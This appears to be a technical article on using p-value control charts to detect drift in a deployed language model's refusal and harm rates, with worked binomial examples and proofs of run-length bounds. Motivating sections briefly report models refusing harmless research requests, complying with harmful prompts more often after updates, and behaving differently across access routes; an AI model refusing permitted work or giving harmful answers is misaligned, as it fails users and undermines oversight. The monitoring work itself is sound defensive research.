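# P-value control charts for a deployed model's refusal and harm rates: what average-run-length bounds guarantee

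## Watching a deployed model with a control chart

A control chart plots a measured property of a process over time and includes a rule for deciding when a new point is too far from normal for chance to explain it. Walter Shewhart devised the first one at Bell Labs in the 1920s, when the company's engineers wanted fewer failures in telephone equipment they had to bury. Manufacturers have since used control charts to detect problems on production lines.

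A control chart can also monitor a large language model after its release. In each period, such as a day, an operator collects a batch of the model's responses and calculates the refusal rate, the harm rate or both. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines the request. The harm rate is the share that a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) judges harmful. A p-value chart converts each period's rate into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the rate would be surprising for a model behaving normally. The chart raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a fixed level α. The method's main attraction is a proven lower bound on the average time until a false alarm.

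### Why behaviour changes after release

A model served over the internet relies on more than its weights, the numbers produced by training. A system prompt gives it standing instructions, filters screen requests and answers, and software and hardware run the whole system. The provider can change any of these without changing the name customers use to call the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes providers who update weights, safety policies and serving systems behind an unchanged address, so the model may start refusing requests it used to answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists some likely reasons for such changes. A provider may patch a model against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards), and some may quietly switch to a compressed version to save money or to a lighter model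 at peak hours.

Accidents and sabotage also change a model's behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic post-mortem on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also enter through the documents a model looks up or the outside tools it calls.

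The obvious danger is that a model starts refusing fewer harmful requests. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors, and had people rate the answers for harm. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer rose for the GPT and Claude models and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. The size of the rise is unclear, because the paper reports Claude's rate as below 3% for the older model and 19–20% for the newer one, yet gives the overall increase as 10%. These were announced new releases, so the comparison is weak evidence about silent drift, but it shows that behaviour can change a lot between versions.

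A rise in refusals of harmless requests does harm that is harder to see. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design prompts, because researchers now use such models to run automated pipelines in which a refusal at any step ends the whole run. It found that Claude Opus 4.7's refusals separated risky prompts from harmless ones less well than those of earlier versions, with a 65% fall in the paper's index of separation. The model was no better at catching prompts that could serve a weapons programme as well as a laboratory.

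An overall refusal rate can hide a drop in refusals of harmful requests and a rise in refusals of harmless ones, because the two can cancel out in the total. An operator who cares about both needs a chart for each. The harm rate also needs the refusal rate beside it because, as Ford and colleagues stress, a refusal counts as a harmless answer, so a model that declines nearly everything scores very well. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that refusal rates on harmful and on benign prompts also feed into the model cards that companies publish at release. A silent change after release would leave those figures out of date.

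### Evidence of unannounced changes

The broadest measurement comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Their method is very cheap because each request sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or fragment of a word, in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and these shift when almost anything in the system changes. They also vary between identical requests, because servers process many users' requests together and on different hardware. The researchers therefore compared averages over adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint.

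This turned up 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. The rate over 42.8 endpoint-years of observation was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but it varied widely by provider, with 2.2 a year at Fireworks and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The changes are only suspected because there was no record of true changes to check them against. Among the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The threshold was so strict that the count probably misses small changes. A shift in log probabilities may come from new weights or from a new version of the graphics software, and it can occur without changing any refusals.

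*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks refusals over time. Its system, AI Watchman, prompts models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records which requests they decline. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more Israel-related content, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing content on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues present these changes as leads for further investigation, which seems right, because they track 52 categories of topics across several systems, and with that many series, chance alone will produce some jumps.

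Some evidence suggests that refusal behaviour is stable. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that it varies less within a family of models than between families: from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unnecessary refusals on one test rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. But that result concerns fixed snapshots of models, and a hosted service adds filters and system prompts that the weights do not determine. Chishti and colleagues cite one of the best-known examples of drift: between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". Chauvin and colleagues note that the study compared explicitly different versions, which makes it weaker evidence of drift than it seems.

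So there is good evidence that deployed models change unannounced, but thinner evidence that these changes often alter refusals or harm. Operators have no settled way to find out. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. They call best practices and validated methods for monitoring "nascent" and find no trusted standards for tools. The gaps they record include a performance baseline, a threshold for how much deviation should trigger a review, and a way to detect drift, all of which a control chart has to supply. They also leave open how often to monitor. One workshop participant said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly was found. The report collects practitioners' views and does not measure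 how many companies monitor what, but nothing in it suggests that operators already share a method with known error rates.

### The chart, the p-value and the run length

Shewhart's original chart has a centre line at the normal average and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits calls for an investigation. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a healthy process produces such a point with probability 0.27%, or about once in 370 periods. That figure depends on the normal distribution, and a count of a few harmful answers a day does not follow one.

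Using p-values means the chart doesn't depend on the data having a particular distribution. The null hypothesis states precisely what normal behaviour is, for instance that the harm rate is 1%. While it is true, the process is in control and any alarm is false. The p-value for a period is, roughly, the probability that an in-control process would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, require only that the p-value be valid, meaning that when the process is in control, the p-value is at or below any level u with probability at most u. A valid p-value is therefore at or below 0.01 in at most 1% of in-control periods.

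The Shewhart rule for p-values raises an alarm in any period whose p-value is at most α, ignoring all earlier periods. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm in a single in-control period. The run length is the number of periods up to and including the first alarm, and the average run length (ARL) is its expected value while the process stays in control. A long ARL is desirable because any alarm raised while the process is in control is false. The detection delay is the number of periods from a real change to the first alarm that follows it, and it should be short. Lowering α lengthens both the ARL and the detection delay.

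Operators want a guarantee on the ARL because each alarm takes someone's time to investigate, and people stop investigating when most alarms are false. A daily chart with a false-alarm rate of 1% produces between three and four false alarms a year. If real changes arrive at the 0.86 a year that Chauvin and colleagues estimated, about four alarms in five are false even on a chart that catches every change. Chishti and colleagues, who set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, note that strict thresholds raise too many false alarms while lenient ones miss serious regressions. An operator can estimate the ARL by simulation, but the estimate holds only for a process that behaves like the simulated one, and nobody has a trustworthy simulator of how a hosted language model varies from day to day.

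P-value charts were developed to address this calibration problem. Page in 1954 and Roberts in 1959 introduced charts that accumulate evidence over many periods, which helps detect small, lasting changes, but their false-alarm behaviour is hard to derive outside special cases such as normal data. Grigg and Spiegelhalter derived p-values for Page's kind of chart in 2008, and a year later other statisticians used p-values to monitor many processes at once. In 2013, Li, Qiu, Chatterjee and Wang proposed plotting the p-value itself. A p-value has the same meaning whether a period has 50 observations or 5,000, and it indicates how strong an alarm is. A large value also gives some reassurance that the process is stable, so the operator can wait longer before sampling again.

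In January 2026, Nguyen and Wang added two lower bounds on the average run length (ARL) that require no model of the process. The ARL is at least 1/α periods if each p-value is valid given everything observed in earlier periods, and at least (1 + 1/α)/2 periods if each is valid only on its own.

### What the chart watches

The term "safety monitor" can also mean a tool that checks a single output as a deployed model produces it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor of this kind. A second model scores the text so far for safety, and when the score drops below a threshold, the monitor can halt the answer or call in a human. A false alarm interrupts one harmless answer, whereas one on a control chart sends engineers to look for a fault in the whole system.

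A control chart can show whether unsafe outputs have become more common since last month, which a monitor that judges each output separately cannot. But the chart counts harmful answers only after users have received them, so it cannot protect those users. The monitor's flags can serve as the labels for the chart, but any errors in them carry over to the chart. On one set of red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful answers, the monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe cases.

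An operator must also choose whether to take prompts from a fixed test panel or from live traffic. With a fixed panel, the model receives the same prompts every period. AI Watchman works this way, as does log-probability tracking, which uses a panel of one letter. If the answers change by more than chance allows, the users cannot be the cause, so the operator can look for it in the model, the filters, the serving software or the grader. With live traffic, the batch is a sample of real users' requests. It shows the behaviour that affects people, but the refusal rate can double because a news event changed what users ask about, even though the model has not changed. A fixed panel avoids that confusion but covers only the prompts in it.

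The route used to send the panel to the model also matters. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused in all fifteen runs to give a reliability score to a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. When called through the API, the same version returned a score of 25 every time. An operator who sent the panel by only one route would have missed how the model behaved for users on the other.

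### A running example

Suppose an operator sends the same 500 harmful prompts to a model once a day, and a grader marks each answer as harmful or not. Normally, 1% of the answers are harmful, or five a day on average. The operator wants to know if the harm rate has risen and sets α = 0.01.

If the answers are independent and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, a day with eight harmful answers has a p-value of about 0.13. An unchanged model would do this badly or worse on roughly one day in eight, so the chart raises no alarm. A day with twelve harmful answers has a p-value of about 0.005, which does raise an alarm. The two bounds on the ARL are 100 days and 50.5 days. A second chart, on a panel of harmless prompts, could detect a rise in needless refusals in the same way.

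The example assumes the 1% baseline is known exactly. In practice, an operator has to estimate it from a baseline sample of earlier responses, collected while the model was behaving normally, and the error in that estimate affects every later p-value.

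## Turning a day's responses into a valid p-value

An operator turns a day's responses into a p-value by labeling each response, counting the labels and calculating how often an unchanged model would give a count at least that extreme. The simplest calculation assumes that responses within a day are independent, but in real batches they often are not.

The labelling rule must be fixed before monitoring starts, because anyone who settles borderline cases after seeing the count can push the p-value to either side of α. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sorts answers into a few categories and decides in advance which one counts as good. For requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, the categories are refusal and compliance. For questions about being shut down or modified, conditional acceptance counts as a failure.

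The model's settings also need to stay fixed. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, and saw almost no effect on its answers when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who switched reasoning off halfway through could therefore record a jump in the harm rate with no change in the weights.

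### The binomial p-value

In symbols, a p-value P is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

Pr(P ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, require this inequality to hold for every possibility the null hypothesis includes. If the null is "the harm rate is at most 1%", the inequality must hold whether the true rate is 0.3% or exactly 1%.

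Suppose that a batch has n responses and that each is harmful with probability p₀, independently of the others. The number of harmful responses, X, then follows a binomial distribution. If the operator observes x of them, the one-sided p-value is the probability of x or more:

p(x) = Pr(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, k) p₀ᵏ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from x to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n.

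To prove that this p-value is valid, let c be the smallest count whose p-value is at most a given level u. Larger counts have smaller p-values, so the p-value is at most u exactly when the count is at least c. If the true rate is p₀, this happens with probability Pr(X ≥ c), which is the p-value of c and so is at most u. If no count has a p-value that small, the probability is zero. A true rate below p₀ makes high counts rarer, so the result holds for the whole null hypothesis. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) gives the general result that a p-value built from the upper tail of any test statistic is valid, even if the statistic is discrete, as a count is.

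Statisticians call this the exact binomial test, but Fay and Hunsberger found at least four meanings of "exact" in the literature. Here it means that the p-value is valid and is computed from the binomial distribution without approximation. The false-alarm rate need not equal α, and in the running example it is only about half of α.

### Where the alarm falls in the running example

For 500 prompts a day, a normal harm rate of 1% and α = 0.01, the binomial distribution gives these values:

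| Harmful answers out of 500 | Chance of exactly this many | p-value (this many or more) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.6% | 0.560 | No |
| 8 | 6.5% | 0.132 | No |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.031 | No |
| 11 | 0.80% | 0.0132 | No |
| 12 | 0.33% | 0.0052 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.13% | 0.0019 | Yes |

The alarm triggers at 12 harmful answers, a rate of 2.4%. An unchanged model reaches that count on 0.52% of days, so the false-alarm rate is about half the 1% limit set by α. If days are independent, the average wait for an event with daily probability q is 1/q days, so the ARL is about 192 days rather than 100.

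The gap arises because counts are whole numbers. No count has a p-value between 0.0052 and 0.0132, so every α from 0.0052 up to just below 0.0132 produces the same chart. An operator can't get an ARL of 100, because an alarm at a count of 11 gives about 76 days and an alarm at 12 gives 192.

The slack makes the chart less sensitive. If the harm rate doubled to 2%, the chart would raise an alarm on about 30% of days, compared with about 37% for a chart that used the full 1% false-alarm rate.

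The traditional three-standard-deviation limit happens to give the same threshold. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) describes this limit as still the usual choice. The standard deviation of the count is 2.22, so the upper limit is 5 + 3 × 2.22 = 11.7, and 12 harmful answers again raise the alarm. Under the normal approximation, a false alarm above that limit would occur on average once in 741 days, but under the binomial distribution it occurs once in 192.

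A p-value from the normal approximation has the same fault. For 11 harmful answers it is 0.0035, or 0.0067 with a continuity correction. Either would raise an alarm, although an unchanged model gives 11 or more harmful answers on 1.3% of days. Neither p-value is valid, so a chart that uses either one loses its guarantee.

### Using the whole of α

A random number can fill the gaps between counts. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, give the standard formula for the randomised p-value:

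P = Pr(X > x) + U · Pr(X = x),

where U is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data. For a given count x, this spreads the p-value evenly over an interval whose length is the probability of that count. The intervals for all the counts fit end to end and cover the range from 0 to 1. The p-value is therefore exactly uniform when the process is in control, and Pr(P ≤ u) equals u at every level.

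In the running example, a day with 11 harmful answers gets a p-value between 0.0052 and 0.0132, depending on U. The chart raises an alarm if U is at most 0.596, which happens on about 60% of such days. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 1%, and the ARL is exactly 100 if days are independent.

The drawback is that the alarm may depend on the random draw. Two operators who each see 11 harmful answers and draw their own U would reach different decisions 48% of the time. Similarly, Fay and Hunsberger calculate that two researchers using a randomised test to compare one success in six with seven in nine would disagree 41.7% of the time. An engineer called in to investigate an alarm may reasonably object to this. The operator must also draw U only once a day, since drawing again after an unwelcome alarm invalidates the guarantee.

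Habiger and Rudra reduce the randomness by ranking the outcomes that share a total. With five trials and four successes, for instance, the position of the single failure can settle most of the ties that would otherwise be broken at random. The method needs the probability of every pattern of successes and failures. They assume identical trials, so all patterns with the same total are equally likely. That assumption does not hold for a panel whose prompts fail at different and unknown rates, so the method does not carry over directly.

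The mid-p-value, a popular compromise, replaces U with ½. It needs no random draw but is not valid. For 11 harmful answers it equals 0.0092, so the chart would raise an alarm at 11, giving a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and an ARL of 76 days. Fay and Hunsberger recommend mid-p methods only when validity is not essential. An operator who chose a p-value chart for its guaranteed ARL is better off accepting the slack in the ordinary p-value.

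### Prompts that fail at different rates

The binomial formula assumes that every response has the same chance of being harmful. This is reasonable for live traffic if the batch is a random sample of requests, because each draw then has the same chance of leading to a harmful answer, however varied the requests are. In a fixed test panel, the chance can differ between prompts. The model may refuse some prompts every time and answer others harmfully one time in four.

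The count of harmful answers, S, is then a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes with their own probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and its distribution is called the Poisson binomial. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give its variance, where p̄ is the average of the probabilities:

Var(S) = n p̄ (1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

The first term is the variance of a binomial count with the same mean. The second term reduces that variance whenever the prompts have different failure probabilities, so the daily count varies less than the binomial count would. For example, a prompt that always fails or never fails adds no variance.

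A smaller variance does not by itself settle what happens far out in the tail, where the alarm is. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, supplied the missing result. In the form that Tang and Tang state, if X is the binomial count with the same n and the same mean, then

Pr(S ≤ k) ≥ Pr(X ≤ k) for every whole number k from the mean n p̄ up to n.

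Subtracting both sides from 1 gives Pr(S ≥ k + 1) ≤ Pr(X ≥ k + 1). So for any count at least one above the mean, the uneven panel is no more likely than the binomial to reach or exceed it. The mean in the running example is 5, so this covers every count from 6 up, including the alarm threshold of 12. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.52% for any set of 500 failure probabilities that averages 1%.

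It can be much lower. Suppose that 480 of the prompts never draw a harmful answer and the other 20 do so a quarter of the time. The average is still 1%, but 12 or more harmful answers occur on only 0.09% of days, or about once in 1,070. Gleser (1975) showed that, for counts a little further above the mean than Hoeffding's result requires, averaging the probabilities towards one another never makes high counts less likely. A chart for an uneven panel therefore raises fewer alarms, including fewer of the ones the operator wants.

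When the count is near its mean, the binomial p-value can violate the formal definition of a valid p-value. If five prompts always fail and the rest never do, the count is 5 every day and the p-value is always 0.560, so the probability of a p-value at or below 0.57 is 1. This does not invalidate a Shewhart rule with α = 0.01 because, as Nguyen and Wang point out, their weaker bound needs the inequality only at the α in use. Anyone who wants validity at all levels, for example to average p-values over several days, can record a p-value of 1 whenever the count is at or below its expected value.

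This null hypothesis concerns only the panel's average, so changes can also cancel out within a single panel. If some prompts become more dangerous and others safer by the same total amount, the average stays the same and the chart has no change to detect.

### When the baseline is itself a sample

An operator can sometimes choose p₀ directly, for instance when a contract or safety policy permits a harm rate of 1%. More often, the operator defines normal behaviour as whatever the model did during a baseline period. The null hypothesis is then that today's responses come from the same distribution as the baseline responses, and the test has to account for sampling variation in both sets of responses.

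For counts, the usual choice is Fisher's exact test. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out its model: the two counts are independent and binomial, with a common rate under the null hypothesis. The test treats the total number of harmful answers as given. If nothing has changed, those m harmful answers lie at random among all N responses, and the number that falls in today's batch of n₁ has the hypergeometric distribution,

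Pr(k harmful today) = C(m, k) · C(N − m, n₁ − k) / C(N, n₁).

The unknown common rate has dropped out of the formula. The one-sided p-value adds these probabilities from today's count upwards.

With a baseline of 5,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, Fisher's test gives a day with 12 harmful responses out of 500 a p-value of 0.0089, compared with 0.0052 when the 1% rate is known. This is still just low enough to raise an alarm. A small baseline makes the chart much less sensitive. If the baseline were a single day with 5 harmful responses out of 500, the p-value would be about 0.07, and the chart would need 17 harmful responses to raise an alarm. Fay and Hunsberger suggest unconditional exact tests, which do not fix the total, for users who want more power and can accept slower computation.

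Fisher's test also needs more care on a fixed panel, because Hoeffding's inequality, which covers a comparison with a known average rate, does not automatically cover a comparison of two samples built from the same prompts when rates differ across those prompts.

If the grader gives each response a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare today's whole distribution of scores with the baseline distribution. The test statistic is the largest difference, over all possible scores, between the share of baseline responses at or below a score and the same share today. Nguyen and Wang build a chart this way, with batches whose size varies over time. The test assumes that all the scores are independent draws and, in its standard form, that the distribution is continuous, so that ties do not occur. A seven-point grading scale produces ties,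 which usually make the p-values larger than they need to be.

The test is good at detecting broad changes in the scores but poor at detecting changes in rare responses. With 5,000 baseline scores and 500 new ones, an alarm at α = 0.01 requires the two cumulative distributions to differ by about 7.6 percentage points at some score. If the only change is that the share of responses scored as harmful rises from 1% to 2%, the true gap is one point, which is too small to detect reliably. An operator who cares about a rare kind of failure should track the number of those failures directly.

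Conformal p-values need the weakest assumptions. The operator chooses any score that is high when something looks wrong, such as the day's harmful count, and ranks today's score among n baseline scores:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as large as today's) / (n + 1).

*ConfHit* (2026), which uses the same construction, explains that the p-value is valid if the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Today's score is then equally likely to take any rank. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but daily scores with a trend or weekly pattern are not. When each score summarises a whole day, the method needs no assumption about how responses within that day relate to one another or how the prompts differ.

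The 1 in the numerator counts today's score, and leaving it out makes the p-value invalid. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) proposes a conformal p-value chart for factories and describes the p-value as the proportion of baseline scores at or above the new one, which omits the 1. With 30 baseline days, a healthy process scores above all of them about once in 31 days. The proportion is then zero, which triggers an alarm at any α, so the false-alarm rate is at least 3.2% whatever α the operator chooses. Burger's rule for setting a limit directly on the scores does include the correction.

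With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a chart with α = 0.01 cannot raise an alarm until it has 99 baseline days. Beyond that point the false-alarm rate changes in steps, because without ties the p-value is uniform on the n + 1 multiples of 1/(n + 1) (*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, 2025). With 99 baseline days the rate is exactly 1%, but with 198 it is only 0.5%, because only one of the 199 possible values is small enough to raise an alarm. Ties, which are common when the score is a count, lower the rate further.

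Randomisation works here as well. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) gives a randomised p-value that is exactly uniform and can fall below 1/(n + 1). With 30 baseline days, this keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, but a day worse than all 30 would raise an alarm with probability only 0.31.

All three tests are valid only on average over the baseline samples the operator might have drawn. *Beyond Validity* (2026) states this explicitly for conformal p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that an "unlucky" baseline can give a user systematically invalid results, which matters for a chart that uses the same baseline every day.

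### Rises, falls and changing batch sizes

A one-sided p-value responds to change in one direction, which the operator must choose before seeing the data. That direction is normally up for harmful answers and down for refusals of harmful prompts. For refusals, the p-value is the probability of a count at or below the one observed. Hoeffding's inequality also applies here, for counts at least one below the mean. If a model normally refuses 99% of 500 harmful prompts, the calculation mirrors the running example, and 488 or fewer refusals trigger the alarm.

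An operator who wants to detect both rises and falls can compute both one-sided p-values and double the smaller. This is valid, as Nguyen and Wang explain, because each one-sided p-value is at or below α/2 with probability at most α/2, so the chance that either is that small is at most α. Another common definition sums the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. *On two-sided p-values for non-symmetric distributions* (2008) notes that the statistical package R uses this version for Fisher's test. The two definitions agree for symmetric distributions but can differ for a count of rare events, which is heavily skewed.

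In the running example, doubling raises the upper threshold from 12 to 13, because 12 harmful answers now have a p-value of 0.0104. Adding up keeps the threshold at 12. Neither definition can trigger an alarm for a fall in the harm rate, because even a day with no harmful answers has a p-value of 0.013 by doubling and 0.012 by adding up. With 1,000 prompts a day, the doubled p-value would trigger an alarm at 2 or fewer harmful answers and at 20 or more.

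Batch sizes change too, particularly with live traffic. A fixed limit on the rate then fails badly. The 2.4% limit that suits 500 responses would, in a batch of 50, raise an alarm at two harmful answers, which an unchanged model produces on 9% of days. A fixed limit on the p-value adjusts by itself. For a normal rate of 1% and α = 0.01, with independent days and batches all of one size, the binomial p-value gives:

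| Responses per day | Alarm at | As a rate | False-alarm rate | ARL in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8.0% | 0.16% | 626 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.34% | 291 |
| 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.52% | 192 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 0.69% | 145 |

The false-alarm rate stays at or below 1% each day for any mix of sample sizes, as long as the sample size does not depend on the responses. If an operator keeps sending prompts until the count looks bad, or stops early because it looks good, the count is no longer binomial.

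Equal p-values can also reflect changes in behaviour of very different sizes. In a batch of 100,000 responses, a harm rate of 1.1% has a p-value of about 0.001 and raises an alarm, while 3 harmful answers out of 50, a rate of 6%, do not. An operator needs to see the rate plotted next to the p-value to judge whether an alarm is worth acting on.

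## The two lower bounds on average run length

Nguyen and Wang prove two lower bounds on the average run length (ARL), which require different assumptions about how p-values from different periods are related. The weaker bound, (1 + 1/α)/2, holds for any relationship, while the stronger bound, 1/α, requires each p-value to remain valid whatever happened in earlier periods.

Both proofs start from the same formula. Let R be the run length. A run length of 3 exceeds the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and in general R equals the count of whole numbers, starting from zero, that it exceeds. Taking the expected value gives

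ARL = E[R] = Pr(R > 0) + Pr(R > 1) + Pr(R > 2) + …

Here Pr(R > m) is the probability that an in-control chart runs for m periods without an alarm. A lower bound on each of these probabilities therefore gives a lower bound on the ARL.

### When each p-value is valid only on its own

Suppose that in every in-control period t the p-value Pₜ satisfies Pr(Pₜ ≤ α) ≤ α, and that the operator knows nothing about how the periods are related. An alarm by period m means that at least one of the first m p-values is at or below α. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. So

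Pr(R ≤ m) ≤ mα, and therefore Pr(R > m) ≥ 1 − mα.

At α = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% in the first 10 days and at most 50% in the first 50. From day 100 onwards the bound is 100% or more and has no content, so only the terms up to m = 1/α help. If 1/α is a whole number b, adding them up gives

The average run length (ARL) satisfies ARL ≥ Σₘ₌₀ᵇ (1 − mα) = (b + 1) − αb(b + 1)/2 = (b + 1)/2 = (1 + 1/α)/2.

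For α = 0.01 the sum is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … + 0.01 + 0, which is 50.5.

If 1/α is not a whole number, the sum stops at ν, the largest whole number below 1/α, and equals (ν + 1)(1 − αν/2). Subtracting (1 + 1/α)/2 from this leaves

(α/2)(1/α − ν)(ν + 1 − 1/α).

Both brackets are positive because 1/α lies between ν and ν + 1, so the simple formula holds for every α. It is almost as good as the full sum, since they differ by at most α/8 of a period.

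The proof uses α only as a ceiling on each period's chance of an alarm, so an operator who knows a lower ceiling can use that instead. In the running example, an alarm at 12 harmful answers has a false-alarm rate of 0.52%, which raises the bound from 50.5 days to about 96.5. This holds however the days are related, provided that the answers within each day are independent. An operator who wants a bound of at least 100 days from α alone needs α = 1/199, or about 0.00503, which raises the alarm threshold in the running example from 12 harmful answers to 13.

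### When each p-value is valid given the past

The stronger condition is that, in control,

Pr(Pₜ ≤ u | everything observed before period t) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

Whatever the history, the chance of an alarm in the next period is then at most α. To get through m periods without an alarm, a chart must first get through m − 1 of them and then through one more. Every history that reaches that last period leaves a chance of at least 1 − α of getting through it, so

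Pr(R > m) ≥ (1 − α) · Pr(R > m − 1).

Applying this m times, starting from Pr(R > 0) = 1, gives Pr(R > m) ≥ (1 − α)ᵐ. The formula for a geometric series then gives

ARL ≥ 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … = 1/α.

At α = 0.01, the chance of reaching day 50 without a false alarm is at least 60.5%, compared with 50% from the union bound. For day 100, the chance is at least 36.6%, compared with 0% from the union bound. The second bound on average run length exceeds the first by 49.5 days, and about 36 of those days come from the terms for runs longer than 100 days (m > 100).

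Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, distinguishes a limit on the chance of an alarm after every possible history from a slightly weaker limit on the average chance over all histories that have produced no alarm so far. The weaker limit is enough to prove that the ARL is at least 1/α. Ramdas also proves a companion result: if the chance of an alarm is at least q in every period, whatever the history, then Pr(R > m) is at most (1 − q)ᵐ. Summing as before shows that the ARL is at most 1/q. A p-value's validity does not guarantee this upper bound, because it puts no lower limit on the chance of an alarm.

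An operator can rely on the stronger condition when each p-value uses only that day's batch, the batch is independent of everything earlier, and the null hypothesis fixes the normal rate in advance. The running example meets these requirements if the model draws its answers afresh every day and the 1% rate is known. Nguyen and Wang also include charts that compare every batch with one stored baseline sample, as long as the batches are independent of each other given that baseline. This seems to be a mistake. If the baseline contains unusually few harmful answers, every later p-value tends to be too small, and an operator who knows the baseline can predict this. Later in the paper, they write that the condition "need not hold" in their own example of a reused baseline.

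### Processes that attain the bounds

Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions, because for each there is a process that meets it exactly.

Nguyen and Wang show that the bound of 1/α is attained when the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance of an alarm is then exactly α in every period, so Pr(R > m) = (1 − α)ᵐ and the ARL is exactly 1/α. The randomised binomial p-value gives this ARL when days are independent. Ramdas shows that if the p-values are valid given the past and the ARL is exactly 1/α, the run length must have the same distribution as with independent uniform p-values, because each term of the sum must equal its lower limit.

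Nguyen and Wang do not show that the weaker bound is attained, but a simple construction does it. Let 1/α be a whole number, draw a single random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and set

Pₜ = U − (t − 1)α, modulo 1,

where "modulo 1" means adding 1 whenever the result would be negative, as often as necessary. It helps to picture the interval from 0 to 1 bent into a circle. Each period moves the p-value back by α around the circle. Moving a uniform random point by a fixed distance leaves it uniform, so every Pₜ is uniform and therefore valid on its own.

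The first alarm comes when the moving point lands between 0 and α. With α = 0.01 and U = 0.374, the first p-value is 0.374, the second is 0.364, and the 38th is 0.004, which triggers the alarm. In general, the first alarm comes in period t when U lies between (t − 1)α and tα. For t from 1 to 1/α, these intervals are equally long and together cover 0 to 1, so the run length is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1/α. Its average is (1 + 1/α)/2, or 50.5 periods at α = 0.01. If 1/α is not a whole number, the same construction attains the full sum (ν + 1)(1 − αν/2).

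These p-values are far from valid given the past. The first one determines when the alarm will occur. Even given only that the first 90 periods had no alarm, the chance of an alarm in period 91 is one in ten, and after 99 periods without an alarm, one is certain in period 100. Ramdas instead uses the same uniformly distributed run length to show that a chart can satisfy Pr(R ≤ m) ≤ mα for every m and still have an ARL of only about half of 1/α.

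After its first alarm, the rotating chart raises another exactly every 100 periods. The operator starts watching at a random point in this cycle, so the first alarm takes only about 50 periods on average.

A deployed model is unlikely to produce p-values in such a strict rotation, and in Nguyen and Wang's simulations with autocorrelated data the average run lengths were well above the weaker bound. But the construction rules out a better general bound, so an operator who wants a guaranteed average run length above (1 + 1/α)/2 has to know something about how the periods are related.

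### Counting false alarms

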